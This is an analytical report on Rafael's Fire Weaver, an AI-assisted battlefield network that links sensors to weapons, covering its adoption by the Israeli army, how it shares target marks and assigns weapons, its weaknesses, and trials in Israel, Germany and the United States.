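# Fire Weaver, Rafael's AI-assisted network linking sensors to weapons

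## What Fire Weaver is and how the Israeli army adopted it

Fire Weaver is a battlefield network made by Rafael Advanced Defense Systems, an Israeli state-owned arms company. It links the soldiers, drones and cameras that spot targets to the tanks, mortars and missile launchers that can hit them, and its software proposes which weapon should engage which target. Rafael launched it in 2018, and in February 2020 Israel's defence ministry announced that it was buying the system for the ground forces of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF). Almost all the public technical detail comes from Rafael or from trade journalists quoting its staff.

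In military usage, a *sensor* is anything that observes the battlefield and reports a target, such as a drone camera, an observation post or a soldier's binoculars. A *shooter*, or effector, is a weapon and its crew. The *sensor-to-shooter loop* is the chain from detecting a target to firing at it, and to "close the loop" is to complete that chain. In Israel Hayom's *Israel's Rafael reshapes urban-warfare with AI, augmented reality* (2020), the reporter Yaakov Lappin called Fire Weaver a "generational jump" in the speed of that loop, though the article quotes only people who work for Rafael.

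The loop is part of a longer process called the targeting cycle. In *The Case for AI-Based Decision Support Systems Oversight* (2024), Mei Ching Liu of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, lists its six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Roughly, an army detects something that may be a target, determines its location, follows it, decides whether and with what to attack it, attacks, and then checks the result. Liu writes that all six steps can take anywhere from minutes to days. Fire Weaver starts working once a sensor has something in view, and Liu places its main role in the "target" and "engage" steps.

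### The problem Rafael set out to solve

Rafael traces the army's need for such a system to the 2014 war in Gaza, which Israel called Operation Protective Edge. The company's usual spokesman on the subject has been Shmulik Olanski, who left the army in 2017 as head of the Armoured Corps and then ran Rafael's Innovation Program Center. In Israel Defense's *Rendering the Target Lifecycle Factor Irrelevant*, a 2018 interview that prints only the initial of his surname, Olanski said the IDF had needed a few minutes on average to close a loop in that war. He said this delay "rendered the military irrelevant on the battlefield."

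Minutes were too long against the enemy the army faced, which Olanski described as an individual or small squad that carries out one task and withdraws, is exposed for a few seconds, and moves easily between military and civilian identities. The fighting takes place in built-up areas full of civilians, where soldiers often have no line of sight to the target and communications are intermittent. The army therefore has to shoot both sooner and more accurately, but the obvious way to be more accurate is to take longer.

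Part of the delay came from describing targets by radio. A soldier who sees a gunman at a window has to describe that window to somebody who is looking at the building from another side, or at a map. Olanski said that infantrymen go out with a promise that the whole IDF is behind them, and then find that "the people at the command center fail to understand" what they want. A Rafael marketing manager whom Israel Hayom identified only as Michal added that older ground radios had too little bandwidth for units to send each other video. Rafael designed Fire Weaver so that the soldier marks the window once, as a point on a shared 3D model of the terrain. Every other user then sees the mark from their own position, and software works out which shooter is best placed.

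Olanski's figure for 2014 comes from a seller, and the IDF does not appear to have published its own, but he had been a senior officer and the complaint is common in armies. His diagnosis leaves out identification. A network can send a window's location to a tank crew in a second or two, but that doesn't show whether the person behind the window is a fighter. If the enemy changes identity as easily as Olanski says, identifying fighters is harder than passing on their location.

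### From missile guidance to a ministry contract

Fire Weaver's core technology came from Match Guide, a technique Rafael had developed for air-launched missiles, in which the missile compares what its camera sees with stored map data and steers by the match. In Valpolini's *Rafael Innovation Program Center*, a 2020 interview for the European trade magazine EDR, Olanski explains that the company adapted the technique for people on the ground by matching the operator's view to a 3D model. One attraction was that this didn't depend on GPS. Rafael's chief executive, Yoav Har-Even, argued at the launch that passing map coordinates from sensor to shooter works only as long as nobody is jamming the satellite signal, as Israel Defense reported in *Rafael Launches New Networked Attack System*. Rafael launched Fire Weaver in mid-2018, around the time of the Eurosatory arms fair in Paris, and an IDF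 battalion tried it in an exercise that August.

Rafael built an interface kit, a box with a circuit board, that connects existing tanks, mortars and launchers to Fire Weaver, because it did not expect any army to replace its weapons just to use a network. Olanski told Israel Defense in 2018 that the company was already in the process of selling the system to several countries.

The IDF was the first to adopt Fire Weaver. Rafael announced this on 3 February 2020 in the press release *Israel Chooses RAFAEL FIRE WEAVER*, which credits three developers: the IDF's ground forces, the defence ministry's Directorate of Defense Research and Development, and Rafael itself. The directorate's project leader, a lieutenant colonel whom Rafael identified as "R", compared the system to an "operational internet". Rafael did not give the price or the number of units. According to the trade publication Defense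 Update, the system's Israeli name means "smart trigger".

Seth Frantzman, in Middle East Forum's *How Israel's 'Fire Weaver' Will Further Its Qualitative Military Edge*, described the purchase as part of "Momentum", an IDF plan to make the army faster and more precise by adding digital technology to soldiers and weapons. He was enthusiastic, but warned that screens can distract soldiers who fight with them, and that gun-sight add-ons do little for a team that uses them badly.

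### How it fits with the command system the army already had

When the IDF ordered Fire Weaver, it already had a digital command-and-control system, which Elbit Systems, another large Israeli arms company, supplies under the army's Digital Army Program. In *IDF orders Fire Weaver network fire control system*, a report for the defence publisher Janes, Cranny-Evans calls the system Tsayad and says Fire Weaver is compatible with it.

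Tsayad is a C4I (command, control, communications, computers and intelligence) system, a type used mostly by commanders and headquarters staff. The army intended Fire Weaver for battalions, which have several hundred soldiers each, and for smaller units. According to Defense Update, its components are in binoculars, spotting devices and weapon sights, and targets and calls for fire also appear on the screens of fire-support units. A headquarters might see an enemy squad as a symbol on a map, while a tank gunner with Fire Weaver looks through the gun sight and sees a marker over a particular window.

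Rafael's Olanski told Israel Defense that Fire Weaver is "a network-based strike system, not a C2 system" (C2 is command and control), and called it a weapon system. Rafael had a commercial reason to make this distinction, since the army already had a command system from Elbit and was not looking for another. The label has also had legal consequences, because lawyers treat a weapon differently from software that advises a commander.

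Fire Weaver runs over any secure tactical radio network but, as Olanski acknowledged, does not work without one. Rafael sells its own radio, BNET, for this purpose. The day before the purchase announcement, Israel Hayom reported that BNET was in service with the IDF but that the IDF was still developing Fire Weaver with Rafael.

### When soldiers were supposed to get it

Published reports give different dates for when Fire Weaver would enter service. Rafael said in a release on 3 February 2020 that the system would serve the ground forces' divisions and become operational "in the coming year". Cranny-Evans, working from Rafael's announcement, wrote that it would go into armoured brigades and be operational during 2020. But Defense Update, reporting the same contract, wrote that full-scale development would take another two years and the first brigade would have the system in 2022.

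The size of the purchase is just as uncertain. In January 2020 a Rafael representative told a conference in London that the system would go into "at least one" armoured brigade. That is far short of equipping the ground forces' divisions, each of which contains several brigades. Frantzman also wrote of divisions, but expected them to receive the system "in the coming years".

Later reports fit the slower schedule better. A year after the order, Defense Mirror's *U.S. Army Assesses Rafael's AI-Enabled Fire Weaver Sensor-to-Shooter System* still mentioned only a contract to supply Israeli ground divisions. In April 2021, Lappin's *Rafael outlines future infantry concept*, published by Janes, reported that many of the systems in Rafael's new infantry range were entering IDF service. The range includes smart binoculars that connect a soldier to Fire Weaver, but Lappin did not say whether the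 binoculars or Fire Weaver were among those systems. In January 2022, Savage (2022), also for Janes, reported that the IDF "will field it across five brigades in around a year's time", which points to early 2023. A single brigade could still have received the system during 2022, as Defense Update had expected, but Savage's wording would be odd if Fire Weaver had been operational since 2020.

Savage's sentence seems to be the last public statement on the schedule. No known report in English or Hebrew names an Israeli brigade that has Fire Weaver. EDR Magazine's *Fire Weaver* index, for instance, runs from December 2019 to May 2023 and lists the Israeli order, the German and American trials, a partnership with the French company Safran and offers to other armies, but no headline mentions delivery to an Israeli unit.

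This silence is weak evidence, because armies often field equipment without announcing it. The IDF may have brought the system in under its Hebrew name or as one component of the larger digital programme. The project may also have been delayed or scaled back. The public record does not show which.

### Whether the IDF has used it in Gaza

If the schedule Savage reported held, five brigades had Fire Weaver some months before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, so its use in the Gaza war that followed would be unsurprising. Several writers on military AI include the system among the IDF's wartime tools, but none of them describes a specific instance of its use.

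The better-known tools on those lists do different jobs from Fire Weaver. The Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Both are used early in the targeting cycle, during intelligence work. Fire Factory plans air strikes on targets that officers have already approved, calculates munition loads and proposes schedules. Fire Weaver deals with what a soldier or drone on the battlefield can see at that moment.

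*Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield* (Mimran and Dahan, 2024) is probably the earliest wartime account to include Fire Weaver. The international law blog Opinio Juris published it in April 2024. Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, both legal researchers in Israel, call Fire Weaver a "third notable system" in a section on the IDF's use of AI. They explain that it selects shooters by location, line of sight, effectiveness and available ammunition. Rafael's 2020 press release lists the same four factors in the same order, so the description probably came from the company. Mimran and Dahan give no unit, date or place for Fire Weaver, but they are more specific about other tools. They write that armoured vehicles "currently operational in Gaza" carry Edge 360, a threat-detection system, and they say how many targets the Gospel produced in an earlier operation.

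Eleven weeks earlier, Mimran and Dahan, with Magda Pacholska and Lena Trabucco, had published a similar survey, *Beyond the Headlines* (2024), through the Lieber Institute at West Point. It covers the Gospel, Fire Factory and even one of Rafael's missiles, but not Fire Weaver. The four may not have known about Fire Weaver, though specialists listing the IDF's AI tools would probably have heard of it if it had been prominent in the first months of the war.

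Liu makes the strongest claim, in a paper from August 2024. It opens with the allegation that the IDF used at least eight AI systems, including Fire Weaver, to support its operation in Gaza. A paragraph later, Liu drops the "alleged" and describes Fire Weaver as one of the systems "that were also used for targeting", but cites no incident to support the firmer wording. Six of the eight names also appear in Mimran and Dahan's post, which suggests that one list was based on the other.

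The most recent discussion is Mimran's article *Artificial Intelligence in the Israel-Hamas War*, in the Winter 2026 issue of JUSTICE. Mimran again includes Fire Weaver in an overview of the IDF's AI systems, citing Liu's paper in a footnote, so the three texts that connect Fire Weaver with the war should not count as three independent sources. Mimran later discusses what could follow "if systems like the Fire Weaver system are deployed by the IDF" without measures to make sure that commanders understand them. This wording is too ambiguous to be strong evidence of whether the army had deployed Fire Weaver, because the "if" may refer to the lack of such measures rather than to deployment itself.

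Human Rights Watch's September 2024 report is the most detailed critical review of the IDF's digital tools, but it does not cover Fire Weaver. It examines four tools: the Gospel, Lavender, a phone-tracking system for monitoring evacuations, and Where's Daddy?, which alerts operators when a marked person enters a particular place. All four rely on surveillance data about Gaza's residents, which was the organisation's main concern, so it is not clear that a network that passes a target from a soldier's binoculars to a mortar crew would have qualified. Human Rights Watch could not document when or where the army was using even these four tools.

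## How the system shares a target and chooses a weapon

In an example similar to one in Israel Hayom's article, an infantry soldier sees gunmen on the fourth floor of a building and marks their window through the smart binoculars Lappin described. The system sends the mark and a short description over the radio network. Rafael calls the mark a *geo-pixel*, meaning a point on the shared 3D model. Software compares the weapons in the area and proposes one. The marked window then appears in that weapon's sight, and the crew can fire if the people who must approve agree.

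Lye's 2021 article *AI on the battlefield* describes much the same sequence from a Rafael promotional video, in which several weapons can fire at marked targets simultaneously. The video shows how Rafael intends the system to work, and most of the claims below also describe the intended design.

The mark can represent a building, a window, a vehicle or a person, Rafael's Olanski told Rojkes Dombe for *Digitizing the Battlefield* (2020). Access restrictions limit who sees it, and each operator receives only the data they need. Friendly troops and civilian sites also appear as symbols in the binoculars and, according to Munoz's *US Army assesses AI-enabled sensor-to-shooter system*, in soldiers' weapon scopes.

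### How one mark appears in many views

Rafael was selling this idea before Fire Weaver existed. At the 2015 Paris Air Show, visitors could pick a target on a touchscreen built from aerial reconnaissance imagery and assign a missile or guided bomb to it, according to AIN's *Rafael Demonstrates The Pixel Revolution* (2015). The underlying technique was Match Guide, which a Rafael representative says in iHLS's *MatchGuide* carries a mark from one live video to another even when the cameras differ in angle and type. The article calls Match Guide "combat proven" in the IDF, but it describes a product for aircraft.

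Rafael has not published the matching method inside Fire Weaver. It does hold a patent on the general problem, by Sroka, Solomon and Bar Yosef (2012), in *Methods and system for communication and displaying points-of-interest*. The patent doesn't mention Fire Weaver, but it explains how such a transfer can work:

1. Every user's computer has access to the same reference image of the area, in which each point has a coordinate.
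2. The computer compares the user's live camera picture with the reference image and calculates a mapping between them, typically a matrix of numbers. It recalculates the mapping as the picture changes.
3. When the first user marks a window, the computer applies that user's mapping to find the window's coordinate in the reference image.
4. The second user's computer receives the coordinate, runs its own mapping backwards, and draws the mark in the right place on the second user's picture.

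Each user's picture only has to match the reference, not the other user's picture, so one can come from a drone and the other from a gun sight, or one from a thermal camera and the other from an ordinary one. If the marked point lies outside the second user's view, an arrow can show which way to turn the camera.

A close-up of one window may contain too little detail to place it on a map. The patent's method therefore matches the close-up to a wide-angle picture from the same camera, then matches that picture to the reference.

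Height causes another problem. In a reference image taken from directly above, the second-floor and fourth-floor windows on one wall appear in almost the same spot. A 3D model separates them, which is presumably one reason Fire Weaver uses one. A second Rafael patent, *Methods for transferring points of interest between images with non-parallel viewing directions*, deals with depth more directly. The computer uses two pictures taken from slightly different positions to calculate how far away the parts of the scene are. It then uses those distances to warp the picture so that it resembles the view from the other user's position, before looking for a match.

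Research outside Rafael supports the principle. *PiLoT*, a paper on locating targets from drones, presents a method that continuously matches live video against a 3D map, so that software can calculate the geographic coordinates of any pixel. It also describes the difficulty of making the method accurate, robust and fast at once. *Metadata-free Georegistration of Ground and Airborne Imagery* (2025) notes that an image rendered from a model can be hard to match with a real one, because the scale and appearance differ and the rendering adds flaws.

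Rafael's public accuracy figure, as AIN reported it in 2015, is that users share a picture "to within a few pixels". The size of that error on the ground depends on the resolution of the imagery. If a pixel covers 10 centimetres of wall, a three-pixel error is 30 centimetres and the mark stays on the right window. At a metre per pixel, the same error is three metres and could put the mark on the next window. Olanski told Valpolini that Fire Weaver can use 3D models from different suppliers, and that "the higher the model resolution, the higher the accuracy".

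### GPS jamming and radio bandwidth

Grid references usually depend on GPS because an observer has to know his own position before he can work out the target's. Image matching finds the target's position by comparing the camera picture with a stored model, which doesn't require satellite reception at that moment. Somebody has to make the model in advance and load it onto the devices. Rafael told Valpolini that a tactical unit could produce one "in a matter of hours", using equipment that in some cases fits on a drone.

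Fire Weaver can fairly be called "GPS-independent" in how it identifies a place, but that doesn't mean every weapon on the network can work without GPS. Many Rafael missiles carry a camera and can compare their own view with the marked scene. An ordinary mortar bomb has no camera, so its crew need the target's coordinates, which the shared model can supply, and an accurate position for the mortar itself. If GPS is jammed, they have to find the mortar's position some other way.

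When Fire Weaver launched in 2018, Israel Defense reported that it also used two older methods to complement Match Guide, grid coordinates and laser designation, in which an observer points a laser at the target. These would be useful in open desert, for example, where a camera may find few features to match. *PiLoT* lists the usual objections to both methods, that satellite navigation is vulnerable to jamming and that laser targeting is costly, cumbersome and limited to a single point.

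According to Defense Update, Fire Weaver also needs less bandwidth than systems that rely on images, video or speech, because it transmits only the geo-pixel and its metadata. As a rough illustration, three coordinates and a short label fit into about 100 bytes, while a modest video stream of one megabit per second takes 125,000 bytes every second. This small amount of data is enough because the receiving device already has the terrain model and its own camera.

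The recipient gets the target's location and a label, but doesn't get the image the observer based the label on, unless somebody sends it too.

### How the software picks a weapon

Defense Update compares the selection step to a market. A unit in contact with the enemy publishes a tender, which is a call for fire with an exact target location. The bidders are the weapons that are in range, ready to fire and within the safety limits. The system looks for the one that can do the job in the shortest time at the lowest cost, and it can handle many tenders at once.

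Some facts make a weapon a better or worse choice. They include the four in Rafael's purchase announcement (location, line of sight, effectiveness and ammunition) and the ratio of cost to effectiveness, which Olanski added when he spoke to Rojkes Dombe. Other facts rule a weapon out. Defense Update lists safety limits, keep-out zones, rules of engagement and "legal aspects", and Valpolini mentions safety distances from friendly troops. An officer might also allow only precision-guided munitions in one neighbourhood.

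Some of these limits are much easier to program than others. A computer can measure the distance from a target to a school if the school is on the map, but a person or another system has to tell it whether a man is a fighter.

Rafael says the soldier who marks the target has no access to the parameters and couldn't weigh them in the time available. That is plausible, since a rifleman is unlikely to know how many missiles a launcher in the next street has left. Without that access, the soldier also can't easily tell why the software chose that launcher.

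### An illustration from the textbooks

Rafael has not published an algorithm for Fire Weaver, but the general task is well known in operations research as the weapon-target assignment problem. The simplest version of that problem, given below, illustrates what such software has to do but does not describe Rafael's code.

Let cᵢⱼ be the cost of using shooter i against target j, measured here in seconds. Let xᵢⱼ be 1 if the software pairs them and 0 if it doesn't. The task is to minimise

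Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

under three conditions: each target gets exactly one shooter, each shooter gets at most one target, and xᵢⱼ = 0 for every pair that the rules forbid. Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025), in *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, set out a close relative of this problem for missile defence, in which several interceptors may share a target.

Now suppose there are two targets and three shooters, with these times in seconds:

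| Shooter | Target A | Target B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tank | 10 | 20 |
| Missile launcher | 15 | 60 |
| Mortar | Out of reach | 5, but barred by a school's keep-out zone |

If the software assigns the fastest weapon to target A first, it picks the tank, which takes 10 seconds. That leaves target B with the missile, which takes 60 seconds, for a total of 70. If the software considers both targets together, it assigns the missile to A (15 seconds) and the tank to B (20 seconds), for a total of 35. Target A is hit five seconds later, but B is hit 40 seconds sooner.

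Taking targets one at a time is called a greedy method. In *A Novel Two-Staged Decision Support based Threat Evaluation and Weapon Assignment Algorithm*, Naeem, Masood and colleagues (2009) criticised the air-defence systems of that period for working this way and failing when several threats arrived together. Standard methods solve the small problem above exactly, and a person could solve it on paper. But a computer has a real advantage when there are dozens of weapons and targets, all moving.

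The mortar could hit B in 5 seconds, but the school's keep-out zone rules it out. If nobody had entered the school on the map, the software would assign the tank to A (10 seconds) and the mortar to B (5 seconds), and the total would fall to 15 seconds. Nothing in the calculation would alert the commander to the missing school, because the arithmetic is correct and a lower total counts as a better solution.

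The published accounts treat civilian harm partly as a limit, through the keep-out zones, and partly as a factor to weigh, since Olanski lists collateral damage among the parameters in the decision and the announcement refers to "minimizing" it. Weighing harm can lead to the same result even when the school is on the map. Suppose the software adds a 15-second penalty for firing near the school instead of forbidding the shot. With the penalty, the mortar counts as 20 seconds against B, and the total with the tank on A is 30, so the software still chooses the mortar for B. The penalty has to exceed 20 seconds before the software returns to the safer pairing. Rafael has not said which harms Fire Weaver forbids outright, which it weighs against speed, or who sets the penalties.

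Autenrieb and Ostermann point out that the simple version also assumes each pairing is independent of the others. In practice, smoke and dust from one weapon can hide the target another crew is about to shoot at.

### How much of this is artificial intelligence

Software could do everything in that example without learning from data. Rafael still describes Fire Weaver as an AI system, and accounts differ on what the AI is. Olanski told Israel Defense in 2018 that Fire Weaver has a "decision-making engine based on machine learning", which drew on Rafael's experience with air-defence and commander-training systems. Valpolini wrote in 2020 of a "self-learning process" that takes in doctrine and new equipment. But Lye wrote in 2021 that the pairings follow rules set in advance at commander level.

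These descriptions can all be true. For example, a learned model might estimate how effective a certain missile would be against a certain kind of wall, while fixed rules decide which shots are allowed. According to the 2018 interview itself, people program the restrictions in advance, and Rafael told Rojkes Dombe that it used simulations to calibrate the system. The most natural reading of the record is that the system uses learned estimates within fixed rules, though this is an inference.

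Rules are easier to check than learned estimates. An engineer can read a rule such as "no mortar fire within 200 metres of a school" and test whether the software follows it, whereas a learned estimate has to be tested on many cases, and again after retraining. Rafael has published neither its training data nor an error rate, so readers can learn little from the term "AI" in its announcements about how the software reaches a proposal. Rafael also says that Fire Weaver complies with MIL-STD-882, a US military standard for identifying and controlling hazards. Compliance is useful, but it doesn't show how often the software proposes the wrong weapon.

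### Whether the system finds targets itself

It is also unclear who, or what, decides that something is a target. In 2018 Olanski said that "each player uploads the target" and the system works out what to do about it. In 2020 he told Rojkes Dombe that the soldier on the ground identifies and marks the threat, and the system chooses the munition. Lye's article, however, describes the sensors as "identifying and then classifying potential targets" and the system as one that "can essentially spot a threat".

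Olanski's version deserves more weight, since he ran the programme and Lye was summarising a promotional video. Both could be right, though, because Fire Weaver accepts reports from many kinds of sensor, and some come with software that recognises targets. Rafael combined the two in its demonstrator for Carmel, an Israeli defence ministry project to test whether two people could operate an armoured vehicle. Valpolini writes that the demonstrator had automatic target recognition, and Defense Update reports that Fire Weaver was a central part of it.

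Fire Weaver can work with automatic target recognition but does not seem to need it. An army using the network could have soldiers mark every target or let a detector mark some of them, and the name "Fire Weaver" doesn't show which arrangement is in use.

### Connecting weapons an army already has

A weapon can be included in the selection only if the network has data on its location and remaining ammunition. Rafael's interface kit, which Defense Update calls an endpoint unit, connects older equipment to the network. Manufacturers can build the connection into newer equipment, and by early 2020 Rafael had done so for its Spike missiles, the Spice 250 guided bomb and Firefly, a small drone that carries a warhead.

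Much of an army's equipment comes from companies other than Rafael. For a demonstration to the IDF in 2018, Rafael connected Fire Weaver to a mortar system and a Skylark drone from Elbit, an Israeli tank, and a surveillance system from Asio. Valpolini (2021), in *Rafael and Safran team up on Fire Weaver and Moskito TI*, published the announcement of an agreement to integrate a hand-held target locator made by Safran. The agreement was a memorandum of understanding, an earlier stage than a finished product.

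Olanski said that armies don't have to change their existing weapon interfaces, although a weapon must meet some minimum conditions. He also said that Rafael had been asked to issue the standard for connecting to Fire Weaver. That request makes sense for a customer who doesn't want to depend on one company each time it adds a new mortar or drone to the network.

### Where it can fail

Fire Weaver's most obvious weakness is that it does not work without a radio link. Olanski told Israel Defense that it performs better on a mesh network, in which each radio can relay messages for the others. Although the system does not depend on GPS, an enemy could still disrupt it by jamming the radios. Partial failure may be worse than complete failure, because a launcher that has lost its connection could still appear on the network with an old position and ammunition count.

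Fire Weaver's resilience to damage also depends on where the calculation takes place. Defense Update describes its core as a "distributed brain", while Olanski, in the interview with Valpolini, called it "the central computer where data are managed". A single computer would be an obvious target, whereas losing one of several that share the work need not stop the system from pairing weapons with targets. Autenrieb and Ostermann describe auction methods in which weapons exchange bids without a central coordinator, which makes the system more resilient but no longer guarantees the best answer. Defense Update's references to tenders and bids may mean that Fire Weaver does something similar, but they could equally be just an analogy.

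In a city under bombardment, a terrain model can go out of date within a day. Sroka and colleagues write that their method can mark an object missing from the reference image, such as a burning vehicle, provided that enough of the rest still matches. A collapsed apartment block is a bigger change. If the software finds no match, the user knows that something is wrong. A false match, for example on a street of identical façades, is more dangerous because the user may not notice that the mark is on the wrong window. The list of protected places also goes out of date. If displaced families move into an empty office building, the keep-out zones are wrong even though the building looks the same in camera images.

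Errors in the reported positions of friendly troops directly affect which weapon the software selects. A squad that has moved 100 metres since its last report may be inside the danger area of a shot that the software rates as safe. Jamming makes this more likely if the squad gets its position from GPS. Matching a camera's view to the terrain model could locate a soldier without satellites, but only if the soldier has such a camera and is pointing it at something recognisable.

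Better location data can't correct a mistake about who the target is. Rafael's marketing manager told the Jewish News Syndicate, in an article reprinted by Israel Hayom, that Fire Weaver's display "eliminates mistakes" because troops who see the right window marked will not hit the one next to it. This is a good argument about location errors, which do kill civilians and friendly troops. But if a soldier mistakes a resident holding a broom handle for a gunman and marks him, that mistake goes to everyone, with a precise location and a standard enemy symbol. Ten people may then see the same symbol, all relying on one soldier's judgement. A gunner with a clear view through the sight might notice the broom handle, if there is time to look.

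## What trials in Israel, Germany and the United States showed

The time a gunner has to look before firing depends on how fast the sensor-to-weapon loop runs. The most specific timings Rafael has given come from a 2018 demonstration in Israel. It has published no timings from later demonstrations in Germany and the United States.

### The 2018 demonstration at Elyakim

Rafael's Olanski told Israel Defense about a demonstration at Elyakim in northern Israel, where the army has a training base. He said the system closed a sensor-to-shooter loop in 17 seconds and took 40 seconds to get from an observation post to the launch of a Spike missile. The average in the 2014 Gaza war, he said, was "a few minutes". If that means three minutes, the first result is more than ten times faster and the second between four and five times faster.

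The Elyakim demonstration most likely took place in August 2018, when an IDF battalion tried the system in an exercise. Olanski said only that it took place "last month", in an undated interview. In late June 2018 the Israeli defence journalist Amir Rapaport wrote in *Fire Weaver vs. Arson Terror* that soldiers would try the system "very soon" in the major summer exercises. But Olanski had already told a Shephard reporter at the Paris arms fair that month that Rafael had demonstrated Fire Weaver to the IDF (*Eurosatory 2018*, 2018). There were probably at least two events, and the Elyakim demonstration could have been the earlier one.

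The comparison with 2014 is weak, partly because it sets individual results against an average. If nine calls for fire in a war took one minute each, and a tenth took 30 minutes because nobody was sure where a friendly squad was, the average would be 3.9 minutes. An army that then staged one of the nine ordinary cases for visitors could report that it had become almost four times faster, even with the same equipment.

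It is also unclear when the timing started. If it started when a soldier marked the target, the 17 seconds exclude the time spent finding the target and determining whether it was a fighter. The 2014 average may include some of that time. The 40 seconds end at the missile's launch, so they exclude its flight to the target. Olanski did not name the sensor or the weapon used for the 17-second result.

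Conditions in the demonstrations also differed from those in Gaza. In a demonstration, crews know that a target is coming and have few other calls for fire. In Gaza, crews were tired and under fire, and had to avoid hitting their own troops and a large civilian population. The enemy also adapts. Rapaport pointed out that after Israel built Iron Dome against rockets, the Palestinians dug tunnels, and that as the army closed in on the tunnels, they turned to flaming kites.

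A fairer test would have the same crews engage similar targets, sometimes with radios and maps and sometimes with Fire Weaver, in varying order. It would record shots at the wrong window as well as the time taken. Rafael has not said how many runs it made at Elyakim, or whether the shots hit. Some of the improvement is probably real, since marking a window is quicker than describing it over the radio, but the published figures are not enough to tell how much.

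The trials offer better evidence of compatibility than of speed. For the IDF, possibly at Elyakim, Rafael linked its own equipment to Elbit's and Asio's using radios from ELTA, another Israeli manufacturer. Olanski said that Rafael had also connected sensors from smaller companies that work with the defence ministry's research directorate. Getting so many manufacturers' products to exchange targets is a real engineering achievement, and it would matter to an army that uses equipment from different manufacturers.

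The defence ministry bought the system about a year and a half later, so it was presumably satisfied with what it saw. But the ministry also helped develop the system, so the purchase isn't an independent judgment of the trials.

### Germany's "glass battlefield" study

Rafael announced the first foreign project for Fire Weaver in December 2019. The German armed forces' procurement office, BAAINBw, had chosen the IT company Atos to lead a study called ErzUntGlas. The name is a German abbreviation for creating a "glass battlefield", where little stays hidden, to support dynamic operations. According to iHLS's *Rafael Teams Up with Partners in Technology for Mobile Operations*, one demonstration experiment was planned each year from 2019 to 2023, followed by project planning up to 2025. Rafael would supply Fire Weaver and its BNET radios.

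The study was mainly about reconnaissance. The Bundesministerium der Verteidigung's *Wehrwissenschaftliche Forschung Jahresbericht 2019*, the German defence ministry's annual report on military research, describes scouting drones, drones that relay communications and provide a mobile phone network for ground troops, and expendable drones for dangerous areas. Two operators would direct them all from a control station, and software would adapt the flight patterns to the terrain. Besides Atos and Rafael, the partners were the Israeli drone maker Aeronautics, the German tank maker Krauss-Maffei Wegmann and the security company secunet.

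The first event took place in November 2019 at a military test centre in Manching, Bavaria. It showed existing components, and the ministry's report says that the invited experts and officers responded very positively. The article doesn't mention Fire Weaver by name, and one of its two authors worked for Atos, so it is partly the contractor's account of its own project.

The Bundesministerium der Verteidigung's *Wehrwissenschaftliche Forschung Jahresbericht 2020* describes a demonstration of Fire Weaver in a test laboratory. The team used standard interfaces to connect Fire Weaver and TACNET, the command system of Germany's "Infantryman of the Future" equipment, to a common network, which combined military radios with a self-contained mobile phone system. Drone sensors detected people, and the team fed the detections into the system. The three writers, two from Atos and one from the procurement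 office, expected a harder problem later, when up to 16 unmanned systems would be reporting at once and an operator would have to verify their findings.

That article discusses strikes only near the end, where it says that a system like this could also speed up engagements, provided someone has defined who acts as sensor, who acts as shooter and who authorizes fire. It adds that a human stays in the chain while reconnaissance becomes more automated. It also calls Fire Weaver an Israeli tactical command system, a label Olanski had rejected two years earlier.

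The laboratory demonstration was probably the one described in Rafael's press release *Transparent Battlefield Study ~ BNET and Fire Weaver Trialled* (2021). According to the release, Atos hosted the event in Paderborn in November 2020, and representatives of the German armed forces and industry attended. Live data came from a Pegasus drone made by Aeronautics, which Shephard's *Rafael demonstrates Transparent Battlefield capabilities for German Army* (2021) identifies as a Rafael subsidiary. Hand-held and vehicle-mounted BNET radios carried data from the drone and Fire Weaver, and the set-up also included Atos's command software.

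Neither Rafael nor the ministry reports a loop time, an error rate or any shots fired. The German work therefore supports only the claim that Fire Weaver can exchange data with a NATO army's soldier system and another company's command software. That matters to a buyer, but it doesn't show whether the software chooses weapons well.

The 2019 plan called for further technical tests at Manching until 2021, field trials from 2022 at Munster, a large army training area in northern Germany, and tactical use by the army's trial units in 2023. It is unclear how much of this happened, or whether Fire Weaver was still part of it. In January 2022 Savage described the German work as demonstrations in support of research. Germany does not seem to have publicly announced an order for Fire Weaver, and a study contract doesn't oblige the ministry to place one.

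### The US Army's experiment at Fort Benning

In January 2021 soldiers tried Fire Weaver at Fort Benning, Georgia, during the Army Expeditionary Warrior Experiment, where the US Army assesses new technology for its infantry. Judging by the published accounts, this was the only foreign trial in which ordinary users operated the system themselves. The main source is again a Rafael press release, *AEWE ~ US Army Assesses Rafael Fire Weaver* (2021).

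Rafael and its new American subsidiary brought the equipment. The Army supplied an assessment team and a platoon from its experimental force, with combat veterans and junior soldiers. After half a day's training, the soldiers operated the sensors and weapons and engaged multiple targets. Photographs with the release show an observation system and a Spike LR missile launcher connected to Fire Weaver. According to Rafael, the platoon achieved effects "in seconds where traditionally it would take minutes or longer". The soldiers called the system intuitive and then demonstrated it to visiting senior officers.

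If a platoon could work Fire Weaver after half a day of training, that counts in its favour, because armies have bought plenty of digital equipment that soldiers found too awkward to use under pressure. But these soldiers belonged to a unit that tries out new equipment, so they may have learned faster than a typical platoon would. A system is also easier to use on a range than when the radio link is poor and the terrain model is out of date.

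Rafael gave no exact figure for "seconds", no number of engagements and no comparison run without Fire Weaver. It also didn't say whether the soldiers fired live weapons at these targets or simulated the shots. Rafael did fire a real missile at the event, the shoulder-launched Spike SR, in what Janes (2021) reported was that weapon's first launch in the United States. But the Spike SR was a separate product shown alongside Fire Weaver, so its launch isn't evidence of how well the network performed.

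The Army's assessment team presumably wrote up its findings, but they do not appear to be public. Janes's report on Fire Weaver draws on the company's statement. Lye later wrote of "successful trials with the German and US militaries" but gave no standard for success set by either army.

Rafael said that senior Army leaders had discussed including Fire Weaver in further events, such as the next year's Expeditionary Warrior Experiment and Project Convergence 22, a larger Army experiment. A year later, in early 2022, a company spokesperson told Savage that Rafael intended to demonstrate the system to US forces. There is no known American purchase.

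### Selling it abroad

Rafael relies on the Israeli order in its export pitch. It mentions the order at the end of its press release about Fort Benning, although the American soldiers' experience had nothing to do with that contract. Its other main argument is compatibility. Rafael presents Fire Weaver to the US Army as an open, modular application that runs with existing battle management systems, so a customer can keep its weapons and command software. In the pitch to the Germans, Yoav Wermuth, Rafael's head of command and communications systems, added that allied forces could share the same visual language.

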